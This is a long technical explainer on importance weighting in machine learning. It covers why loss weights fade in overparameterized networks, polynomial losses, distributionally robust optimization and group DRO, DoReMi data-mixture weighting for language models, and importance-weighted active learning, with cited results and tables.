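These results about linear models led Byrd and Lipton to ask whether practical networks behave the same way. In their main experiment, presented in 2019, they trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They used 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained the network for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) from nine random starting points, and measured at intervals the fraction of test images it labelled as dogs.

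Early in training, the fraction depended strongly on the weights, but the dependence faded, and after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the two. The same was true for pictures of things absent from the training data, such as ships. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85% throughout. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models with the same weights but different random starts. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which vary less than single runs, but the comparison still suggests that the weights mattered no more than the random start.

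The weights' effect also faded for cars and trucks, for another optimizer, and for BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained further to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, but the models trained on the most heavily weighted data took over 100 to settle. In all the experiments, the models' predictions began to converge only long after they had reached perfect accuracy on the training data.

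Weights might also have no effect because a clear picture of a cat has only one right label, so the same flexible model would be best under every weighting. Byrd and Lipton tested this explanation by flipping 5% of the labels in each class, which makes the best model depend on the weights. If one class has 256 times the weight of the other, a clear picture from the lighter class has a 93% chance of being labeled as the heavier class in the weighted data. At any ratio above 19, the model with the lowest weighted risk would assign every picture to the heavier class. The trained networks did not do this, and their predictions hardly depended on the weights. So the weights had lost their effect because the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones.

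Three common additions to training had different effects:

- L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared parameters, restored some of the effect. It stops the parameters from growing without limit, which is what makes the weights negligible.
- Dropout, which sets randomly chosen hidden values to zero during training, did not restore it. Dropout does not penalize large parameters.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, preserved some of the effect in a deeper network even after 1,000 epochs. The mechanism was unclear, because the parameters of the final layer still became large.

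Relying on L2 regularization to preserve the weights' effect is awkward because the strength of that effect then depends on the size of the penalty, which a designer normally chooses for other reasons.

When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the final network assigned more pictures to the other class, and weighting the remaining examples did not undo the change. Resampling and reweighting can have the same expected objective, but they can still lead to different networks when the network fits all its training data, because it must fit even an example with a tiny positive weight but not one that was discarded.

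### How slowly the effect fades

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain both the fading and its slowness. For a linear model on separable data, they bound the distance between the current direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction after $t$ steps by a constant times

$$\frac{\ln n + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\ln t}.$$

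Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ bounds how large or small the weights may be, and $\gamma^*$ is the widest possible margin. The distribution $p^*$ describes how much each example determines the maximum-margin separator, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how quickly the model approaches the limit but not the limit itself. Putting more weight on examples near the boundary speeds up convergence.

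Since the denominator contains only the logarithm of $t$, halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. In the two-example problem, raising the slope from 10 to 20 multiplies the total number of steps by about 22,000. In practice, then, a network may stop training while the weights still have a considerable effect.

If a linear model cannot separate the classes, the weights permanently affect what it learns. As when fitting a line to a parabola, the model cannot fit every point, so the weights influence which points it fits better. Xu and colleagues split the data into a part that a linear model can separate and a part that it can't. The weighted loss on the inseparable part has a single finite minimizer, which depends on the weights, and training converges to it.

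For nonlinear networks with a very small penalty, they prove that the margin approaches its largest possible value whatever the weights, as long as they are bounded. This does not imply that networks trained with different weights become the same, since different networks can have the same margin. The theorem requires that multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, which rules out the constant terms that most networks include.

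### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that the loss is to blame, rather than the size of the network. Under log loss, an example's contribution shrinks exponentially with its score, which is why multiplying it by a constant makes so little difference. They propose a loss that shrinks only as a power of the score, and takes the form

$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{(z-\beta+1)^{\alpha}}$$

once $z$ reaches some value $\beta$. Below $\beta$ it can be an ordinary log loss, scaled to join up. For a linear model on separable data, the direction of the parameters then tends to the one that minimizes $\sum_i w_i/z_i^{\alpha}$ among all directions that classify every example correctly. This direction depends on the weights however long training continues.

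With $\alpha=1$, the positive example's score in the two-example problem ends up $\sqrt[3]{w}$ times the negative example's. For a weight of 256, the boundary settles at $x=-0.73$ instead of returning to 0. The cube root also suggests that the usual correction weights are too small for this loss. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for two clusters of examples in a space with many more dimensions than examples. If one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training but the two are equally common in use, a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rare class makes the test error go to zero as the problem grows, provided the clusters are far enough apart. In some of these problems, the maximum-margin separator's error is always at least 1/8.

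They tested the loss on two image tasks. One used ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in the test. The other was to distinguish blonde from dark hair in photographs of faces. The four combinations of hair colour and sex had between 33 and 1,446 training examples each but were equally common in the test. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. The stronger weights in the table are the correction weights raised to the power 1.5 in the animal task and 2 in the face task, and each figure is the average test accuracy of ten runs.

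| Task and weights | Log loss | Polynomial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, equal | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Animals, correction | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Animals, stronger | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Faces, equal | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Faces, correction | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Faces, stronger | 78.7% | 82.7% |

Weighting helped under the polynomial loss but not under log loss, as the theory predicts. The practical gain is smaller than this suggests, because polynomial loss did worse than log loss without weights. On the animals, polynomial loss beat unweighted log loss only with the stronger weights, and then by only 2.5 points. Stopping early was at least as useful on the faces, where log loss with correction weights reached 84.9% when training ended at the best point on separate validation data. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1% accuracy on the worst group of faces, although with large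 variation between runs, compared with 53.3% for tuned polynomial loss and 43.1% for unweighted log loss.

Early stopping doesn't reliably preserve the effect of the weights. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on realistic tasks in which reweighting methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. Distributionally robust methods that raise the weights of groups on which the model does poorly also have little effect in large networks without strong regularization or early stopping.

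### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work largely confirms that the effect of weights fades as training continues. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and again found that weights affected predictions early in training and that L2 regularization restored part of the effect.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied what weights do before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without reweighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150, but it could not tell the rare digits apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

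They reproduce this pattern in a simplified model that replaces the network's internal representation of each example with freely adjustable numbers. The time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the labels, which is lower for rare classes. If common classes are 10 times as frequent as rare ones, the slowest distinction takes 3.2 times as long to learn as the fastest. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency reduce this ratio to 1.13. The model reaches the same solution with or without the weights. The analysis uses squared loss and covers only the training data, so it explains the speed of learning rather than accuracy on new examples.

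Between the interpolating networks and the limited models there is a gradual transition, which Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated for one common procedure. Developers often keep most of a large network fixed and retrain only its last layer on a small, separate dataset. The result depends on $\delta$, the number of inputs to that layer divided by the number of examples. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share of the examples. For squared loss and two bell-shaped clusters, the weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

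$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual correction weight, which balances the classes and is right when examples are plentiful. With $\pi = 0.2$ it is 4, but with only five examples per input, so that $\delta = 0.2$, the required weight is 7. The required weight goes to infinity as $\delta$ approaches 0.4, and beyond that no weight can equalize the errors. Weights therefore start to lose their effect well before the model can fit every example.

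In tests on photographs, Stromberg and colleagues counted only the directions in which the last layer's inputs varied appreciably, three for faces and two for vehicles. With 20 training examples, their formula gave a much lower error on the worse class than the usual weight. It was less accurate for faces with 1,000 examples, where even the usual weight was not the best, perhaps because the test photographs differed slightly from the training ones.

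### Telling which case applies

The training loss on each group is a natural first check of whether the weights can still matter. If a group's loss is well above zero at the end of training, the weights can still matter for that group. If the squared loss is close to zero on every group, the weights have little effect. A log loss near zero is less informative. In the two-example problem with a slope of 10, the log loss on both examples is below 0.001, yet the weight still moves the boundary more than a quarter of the way to the negative example.

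A more direct test is to train with two very different weightings and compare the predictions on new inputs at several points in training. Runs that differ only in their random start show how much disagreement to expect by chance. If the disagreement between weightings shrinks to that level, either the model interpolates or one model in the class is best under all weightings. A training loss far below the held-out loss is a sign of interpolation, so the weights may have failed to make a correction the designer needed. If the two losses are similar, the class is more likely to be realizable, and the weights were probably unnecessary. Another check is to flip a few training labels, since a network that learns the wrong labels can interpolate.

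If the disagreement persists, the model may be too small, a penalty may be constraining it, or training may be unfinished. A designer can enlarge the model, weaken the penalty and train for longer, one at a time, to see which change removes the disagreement. In Ackermann and colleagues' small test problem, correction weights helped partly because the model was too small.

Large language models usually make about one pass over most of their pretraining data. Each batch is then new to the model, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text. It stays far above zero because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. Such a model does not interpolate its training data, however many parameters it has, so the results on interpolating networks give no reason to expect data weights to lose their effect in pretraining.

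Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested this by changing only the loss weights. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general-knowledge data as mathematics data. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually lowered the knowledge score. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens that also included code, weights that adjusted automatically to each domain's loss raised the GSM8K score by 17 points over equal weights. These are mostly single runs, but the gains in mathematics are too large to be due to chance.

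The weights here probably affected the speed of learning as well as the division of capacity. If both of the shorter runs had fully minimized their weighted losses, giving mathematics more weight could not have lowered the loss on general knowledge. The knowledge score rose slightly, and if that reflects a lower loss, at least the run with equal weights had not finished learning. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to optimization because a loss weight acts like a separate learning rate for each domain. In their theoretical example, a linear model, one set of parameters is best for both domains, so the weights can affect only how close training gets to those parameters in a limited number of steps.

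The same language model can later fit all of its fine-tuning data when a developer trains it for many epochs on a few thousand examples. Even then, the example weights may matter when training stops, as they would have for BERT after the usual three or four epochs.

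## Distributionally robust optimization as a choice of weights

To choose weights, a designer has to know which distribution matters, or at least which examples deserve more emphasis. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) needs only a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions that the model might face in use. It selects the model whose risk is lowest under the worst distribution in the set:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;E_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

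When every distribution in the set is a reweighting of the training data, the inner maximization finds the weights under which the current model does worst.

### Groups and balls

The set often consists of all mixtures of a few named groups, such as patients from different hospitals. The risk under a mixture is an average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. DRO then minimizes $\max_g R_g(\theta)$, where $R_g$ is the risk on group $g$.

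The main argument for DRO is that this maximum bounds the risk on any mixture of the groups. An example is the model that must give the same number for both situation A, where the right answer is 0, and situation B, where it is 1. If 10% of the training data comes from B, ordinary training gives the answer 0.1, which has a risk of 0.01 when the model is used only on A and 0.81 when it is used only on B. DRO gives the answer 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups in the training data, and the risk of that answer is 0.25 on any mixture.

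Another common set is a *ball*, which contains every distribution within a stated distance of the training data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) describes a ball as a set of weight functions. An adversary gives each example a weight $r(x,y)\ge 0$. The weights must average 1, and their distance from equal weights, $E_p[\phi(r)]$, must be at most $\delta$, where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. If $\phi(r)=(r-1)^2$ and $\delta$ is small, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the loss, so DRO penalizes models whose losses vary widely across examples.

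A *Wasserstein* ball is instead defined by how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It therefore includes distributions that no weighting of the training data can produce, because they contain inputs and outcomes absent from that data.

### When fixed weights give the same model

In the one-number example, the DRO answer of 0.5 also minimizes an ordinary weighted average, the one with half the total weight on B. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show how far this equivalence extends. Suppose the set contains finitely many groups, and the risk on each is differentiable at $\theta^*$. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the DRO problem, there are nonnegative weights $w_g$, adding up to 1, for which

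$$\sum_g w_g \nabla R_g(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If no such weights existed, some small change in the parameters would lower every group's risk. The largest risk would then fall, and $\theta^*$ would not be a local minimum. Only groups that tie for the largest risk need a positive weight.

A zero gradient guarantees a minimum if the loss is convex in the parameters, but not in general. In the convex case, the DRO solution therefore minimizes a weighted average with fixed weights. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for continuous convex losses, assuming that the set of distributions and the set of allowed parameters are both convex and compact.

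Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. Słowik and Bottou give an example in which the two group risks are $\tanh(1+\theta)$ and $\tanh(1-\theta)$, apart from a tiny term that keeps the best parameters finite. The larger risk is lowest at $\theta=0$, where both are 0.76. The equally weighted average has a local maximum there and falls to 0.02 at $\theta=3$, where one risk is close to 1 and the other close to −1. No weights make $\theta=0$ a minimum of the weighted average. Similarly, DRO would select the balanced model in the earlier two-task example, but no weighting could.

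The usual DRO algorithms train on weighted data, so they can fail to find solutions that no weights produce. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in very large networks, where training tends to follow paths along which the loss is nearly flat, apart from a few directions in which it curves upwards. They say that a definitive statement needs more evidence.

For an infinite set of distributions, such as a ball, the theorem also requires the gradient to be bounded and vary smoothly. The set must also be *tight*, meaning that one bounded region holds nearly all the probability of every distribution in the set. Sets of image distributions are tight because pixel values are bounded.

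There is also a converse, which holds even without convexity. It concerns *calibrated* DRO, which subtracts a constant $r_g$ from each group's risk before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\big(R_g(\theta)-r_g\big).$$

Any local minimum of a weighted average is also a local minimum of the calibrated DRO problem if each $r_g$ equals the group's risk at that point, because any change that lowered all the differences would also lower the average. For example, ordinary training's answer of 0.1 is the calibrated DRO solution with constants of 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. In this sense, ordinary training is equivalent to DRO that tolerates much more risk for B than for A.

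### The group DRO algorithm

The equivalence doesn't tell a designer which weights to use, because they depend on the solution. Sagawa and colleagues therefore update the weights and the model together:

1. Start with equal weights, $w_g = 1/m$ for each of the $m$ groups.
2. Choose a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for each, and draw an example from it.
3. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply $w_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
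4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, with the step multiplied by $w_g$.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. After one update for each group, the first has 51% of the weight. After 20 updates for each, it has 73% if the losses stay the same. In practice, the first group's loss falls as its weight grows, which slows the shift. An earlier algorithm instead selected the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

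For convex losses with bounded values and gradients, the average of the parameters over $T$ steps provably has a worst-group risk that exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. Training with the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data.

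### When one group is noisier

DRO compares raw risks, which include noise that no model can remove. In the one-number example, let A's outcomes have extra noise with variance $v$. The risks are then $c^2+v$ on A and $(1-c)^2$ on B, plus any noise they share. These risks are equal at $c=(1-v)/2$, which is the DRO answer as long as $v$ is at most 1. The squared errors in the table exclude the noise.

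| Extra noise variance in A | DRO answer | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted average is lowest when $c$ equals B's share of the weight, so the DRO answer is also B's weight. As A gets noisier, B's weight therefore falls from 50% to 25% and then to zero, although the right answers have not changed. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) warns that one very noisy distribution can dominate the maximum in this way, so training essentially ignores the others.

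Giving the model a separate number for each group, $a$ for A and $b$ for B, removes the conflict between them, but the model can still learn the wrong answer for B. The noise variance on A is 0.5, so the risk on A is at least 0.5 whatever the model does. The true answers, $a=0$ and $b=1$, achieve the lowest possible worst-group risk, but so does $a=0$ with any $b$ whose squared error is at most 0.5, which is any value from 0.29 to 1.71. The matching fixed weights put all the weight on A, so they don't constrain $b$. The algorithm can therefore stop before $b$ reaches 1, because B's weight shrinks towards zero once its risk is below A's.

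We can fix both cases by measuring each group's *excess* over the lowest risk any model in the class could reach on that group alone. This is calibrated DRO with $r_g=\min_\theta R_g(\theta)$. Here $r_g$ is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. If the model has one number, the excesses are $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, so the best $c$ returns to 0.5. If it has two, only $a=0$ and $b=1$ bring the larger excess to zero.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) study this method, which they call *minimax regret optimization*, in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. In one of their examples, a model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for two distributions. One always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. Predicting 0.3 is better for the first distribution and slightly worse for the second, so its largest excess is only 0.03. DRO nevertheless selects 0.6, whose largest excess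 is 0.21, because the second distribution has a noise variance of 0.25, which gives it the larger loss under either prediction.

Excess loss can also be the wrong measure. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, three models have the following risks, where 0.51 stands for any number slightly above 0.5.

| Model | Risk on first distribution | Risk on second distribution | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
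| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the largest excess selects model 2, which is barely better than model 3 on the first distribution and far worse on the second. DRO selects model 3, which seems clearly preferable. The problem with minimizing the largest excess is that model 1 is the baseline for the first distribution, even though it is useless on the second.

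*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) gives some idea of when the choice matters. Nietert and Kuhn let the target distribution lie anywhere within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution and measured the excess risk on the target. The best guarantee any method can give is of order $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ is large when the best coefficients are large, or when the residual errors are large compared with the variation of the inputs in their least variable direction.

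Minimizing the largest excess always achieves this order. DRO does too if the model predicts only one or a few quantities. With many inputs and many predicted quantities, its worst-case excess risk can be larger by a factor that grows with the square root of whichever number is smaller. With 100 of each, that square root is 10. DRO still improves on ordinary least squares in the worst case, because ordinary least squares has no finite guarantee of this kind. For sufficiently small shifts, all these methods, including ordinary least squares, are within a constant factor of the best. Nietert and Kuhn also found that a simple penalty on the largest singular value of the coefficient matrix, which limits how strongly the predictions can respond to the inputs, does as well as minimizing the largest excess.

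### Why a ball can leave a classifier unchanged

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that DRO over a ball of weights can be pointless in classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversary can only move weight from correctly labelled examples to wrongly labelled ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate. With $\phi(r)=(r-1)^2$ and $\delta=0.25$, an error rate $e$ becomes

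$$e+0.5\sqrt{e(1-e)},$$

which is 25% for an ordinary error rate of 10% and 40% for one of 20%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst-case error has already reached 100%. This holds for any model class, so limited capacity doesn't help DRO here.

Hu, Niu and colleagues also found little benefit from DRO with the smoother losses that developers use to train classifiers, such as log loss. If the model class contains every function, some DRO solution gives the same labels as the best classifier for the training distribution. If the model class is limited and the model outputs a single score, a DRO solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers such as mislabelled examples. In regression, DRO may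 give real robustness, because the loss used in training is also the one the developer cares about in use.

The ball allows too much freedom because each example can have its own weight. Hu, Niu and colleagues therefore required all examples in a group to share one weight. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, treating each class as a group and letting the class frequencies shift. Compared with ordinary training, grouping lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight. On a dataset of letters, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. DRO over the unrestricted ball lowered the worst-case error only to 34.7%.

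### Group DRO in large networks

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is again to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of faces, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradiction, so examples that contain them but no contradiction are rare.

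They took networks pretrained on other data and trained them further on each task. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO fitted nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero on every group, and minimizing the maximum group loss involved almost no trade-off between groups. They then limited the networks, either with an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength or by stopping early. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

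| Task and setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the penalty, ordinary training left its errors in the smallest groups, and training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. The penalty also brought test accuracy closer to training accuracy, so the gain carried over to the test set. Without the penalty, both networks fitted the training data perfectly, but group DRO still helped on Waterbirds, so the training procedure must have made some difference there.

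Small groups still tend to do worse on new examples than in training. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples and $C$ is a constant they tuned. In calibrated DRO, this corresponds to a lower $r_g$ for small groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

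### Equal group weights as a rival

If the groups are equally difficult, the DRO weights should be close to equal, as in the one-number example without extra noise. A designer could then sample the groups equally often instead of using DRO. Sagawa and colleagues compared equal sampling with group DRO after tuning the penalty and stopping time for each method.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
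|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the gain on the two image tasks, where group DRO's remaining lead is at most about two standard errors. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of others. Unlike fixed equal weights, group DRO can lower the weight of a group that turns out to be easy to fit. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points on the three tasks.

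Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared specialized methods with balancing classes or groups by reweighting or discarding examples. Balancing matched the best methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that knowing each example's group mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. Much of the benefit researchers attribute to robust training may therefore come from selecting the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

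*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the inputs have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Extreme examples determine the boundary of such a classifier, and a larger group tends to contain more of them. Discarding examples from the larger group until the groups are equal in size removes this advantage.

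### Deciding which gaps are acceptable

Equalizing accuracy across groups can lower overall accuracy. Słowik and Bottou fitted a linear classifier to a majority and a minority whose classes had different boundaries. With ordinary training, the classifier was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. With DRO, it was right on 83% and 82%. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), an earlier version of their work, notes that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. If the minority is 10% of the population, overall accuracy falls from about 93% to 83%. It rises only if the minority is more than about 37% of the population.

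There can be good reasons to accept such a loss. Słowik and Bottou give the example of voice assistants that recognize some accents poorly. People with those accents stop using them, so the developer collects even less of their speech and the gap widens. Improving accuracy on the worst group early may prevent this. But if one group's data come from bad cameras, DRO may make the model much worse on every other group to improve it slightly on that one, and getting better cameras would be a better solution.

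They recommend first finding the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach on each group alone. No DRO solution can do better than this on a group, so if the result is unacceptable, the developer needs better data or a different model. Otherwise, the developer can use these best losses as the constants in calibrated DRO, and then look among the deployed system's worst errors for groups missing from the original list. They add that one model for all the groups often has to be larger than the best model for any single group, which is consistent with the view that groups compete for capacity.

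Choosing the constants remains a judgement about which differences between groups are acceptable. DRO makes this judgement explicit, but the mathematics cannot settle it.

### DoReMi and the mixture of language-model data

A language model's training data come from many sources, or *domains*, such as web pages, books and code. In *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey of methods for improving such data, Wu (2026) calls the domains' shares of the data a critical determinant of performance. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose these shares without reference to any particular task.

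DoReMi first trains a small reference model on the default mixture. It then trains a second model of the same size, the proxy, by group DRO on the excess loss

$$\ell_{\text{proxy}}(x)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

with negative values for individual tokens set to zero. A domain gains weight when the proxy does worse on it than the reference model did. A domain of nearly random text gains little, because both models have a high loss on it. After each update, the method mixes in a small equal share for every domain, so no weight falls to zero. Finally, it averages the weights over the whole run and trains a large model on data sampled in those proportions. The developer does not use the proxy itself.

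Xie and colleagues applied this to The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, using two small models with 280 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it needed 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000 to match the accuracy it reached with the default mixture. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one.

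The large model's loss fell on all 22 domains, including those with reduced weights. If a model has fully minimized its weighted loss, no other model can have a lower loss on every domain, so much of the gain must have come from faster learning, or from material in one domain that helped with others, rather than from a better compromise among domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, which leaves more training for the domains in between.

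Their ablation supports using excess loss. Gains were smaller with weights based only on the proxy's loss, which favour the hardest domains, and with weights that favour the domains easiest for the reference model. But the reference loss only estimates the best possible loss. If the reference model learned a domain badly because the default mixture contained little of it, the excess loss there looks small and the domain may get too little weight. Repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the new mixture can help. On GLaM, a dataset with eight domains, one round gave about the same accuracy as equal weights, while two rounds matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

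The weights also depended on the size of the proxy. When the proxy had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi favoured a different collection of web text, and the large model improved less. The larger proxy did worse on all 22 domains than a model of the same size trained on the default mixture. But a new model of that size, trained on data sampled in proportion to the proxy's weights, beat the default on 19 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy did badly because it was trained by multiplying losses by the weights rather than by sampling data according to them. This difference also mattered in An and colleagues' simple example.

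## Active learning: choosing examples also reweights them

DoReMi sets the weight of each existing source of text, whereas in active learning the learner chooses which inputs people will label. If it picks one kind of input more often than that kind occurs in the population, that kind gets more weight in training, even if the loss has no explicit weights.

Suppose situation A makes up 90% of cases and has the right answer 0, while B makes up 10% and has the right answer 1. If the learner requests equally many labels from each, a model that can output only one number for both situations learns 0.5, instead of the 0.1 it would learn from random selection. To correct this, each situation's labels are weighted by its share of the population divided by its share of the labels, so A gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These weights return B's share of the total weight to 10%, and the model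 learns 0.1. A model with a separate number for each situation would learn both answers without any weights, and equal selection would give it more labels for the rare situation.

Here the designer fixed the shares in advance. Most active learners instead choose each input based on the labels they already have, so a learner with a wrong model can fail to select the data that would correct it.

### A mistake that unlimited labels do not correct

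A common strategy is to label a few random inputs, fit a classifier, and then repeatedly request the label of the input closest to the classifier's boundary. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how this can fail permanently. In their example, the inputs lie on a line in four groups. Every classifier the learner can choose has a single threshold and labels inputs to its left negative and inputs to its right positive.

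| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 5% | positive |
| 3 | 5% | negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | positive |

No threshold labels every example correctly. The best one lies between groups 1 and 2 and mislabels only the left half of group 3, for an error rate of 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of group 3 mislabels all of group 2, for an error rate of 5%.

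Five random inputs have a 59% chance of including none from the two small groups. When that happens, the first threshold typically falls near the middle of the line, in group 3, and so does every later query. The learner locates the middle of group 3 more and more precisely but never requests a label from group 2, so its error stays at 5% however many labels it gets. Random sampling would eventually include inputs from group 2 and lead to the better threshold.

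If group 2 had been negative, a single threshold would have classified every group correctly, and the same strategy would have found it quickly. Each query could have halved the interval that contains the threshold, so ten queries would have narrowed it to about a thousandth of its original length. The strategy is efficient because it assumes that a single threshold separates the classes, and it fails when that assumption is wrong. Correction weights can't fix this afterwards, because there are no labels from group 2 to weight.

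Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to sort the unlabelled inputs into clusters, request labels at random within each cluster, and split clusters whose labels are mixed. The learner can request more labels from the more mixed clusters, but noise may then mislead it, as it can mislead DRO. In one of their examples, one cluster is half positive and half negative, and no split can improve it. Another cluster of the same size has 5% exceptions, which a split could separate. The learner requests ten times as many labels from the first cluster as from the second.

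### Random queries with known probabilities

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, avoid this kind of failure by making each query random and recording its probability. Unlabelled inputs arrive one at a time, and for each input $x_t$ the learner takes these steps:

1. Compute a query probability $p_t$ from the input and everything seen so far.
2. Request the label with probability $p_t$.
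3. After a request, store the labelled example with weight $1/p_t$.
4. Fit the model with the lowest total weighted loss on the stored examples.

After $T$ inputs, the weighted estimate of a model's risk is

$$L_T(f) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(f(x_t),y_t),$$

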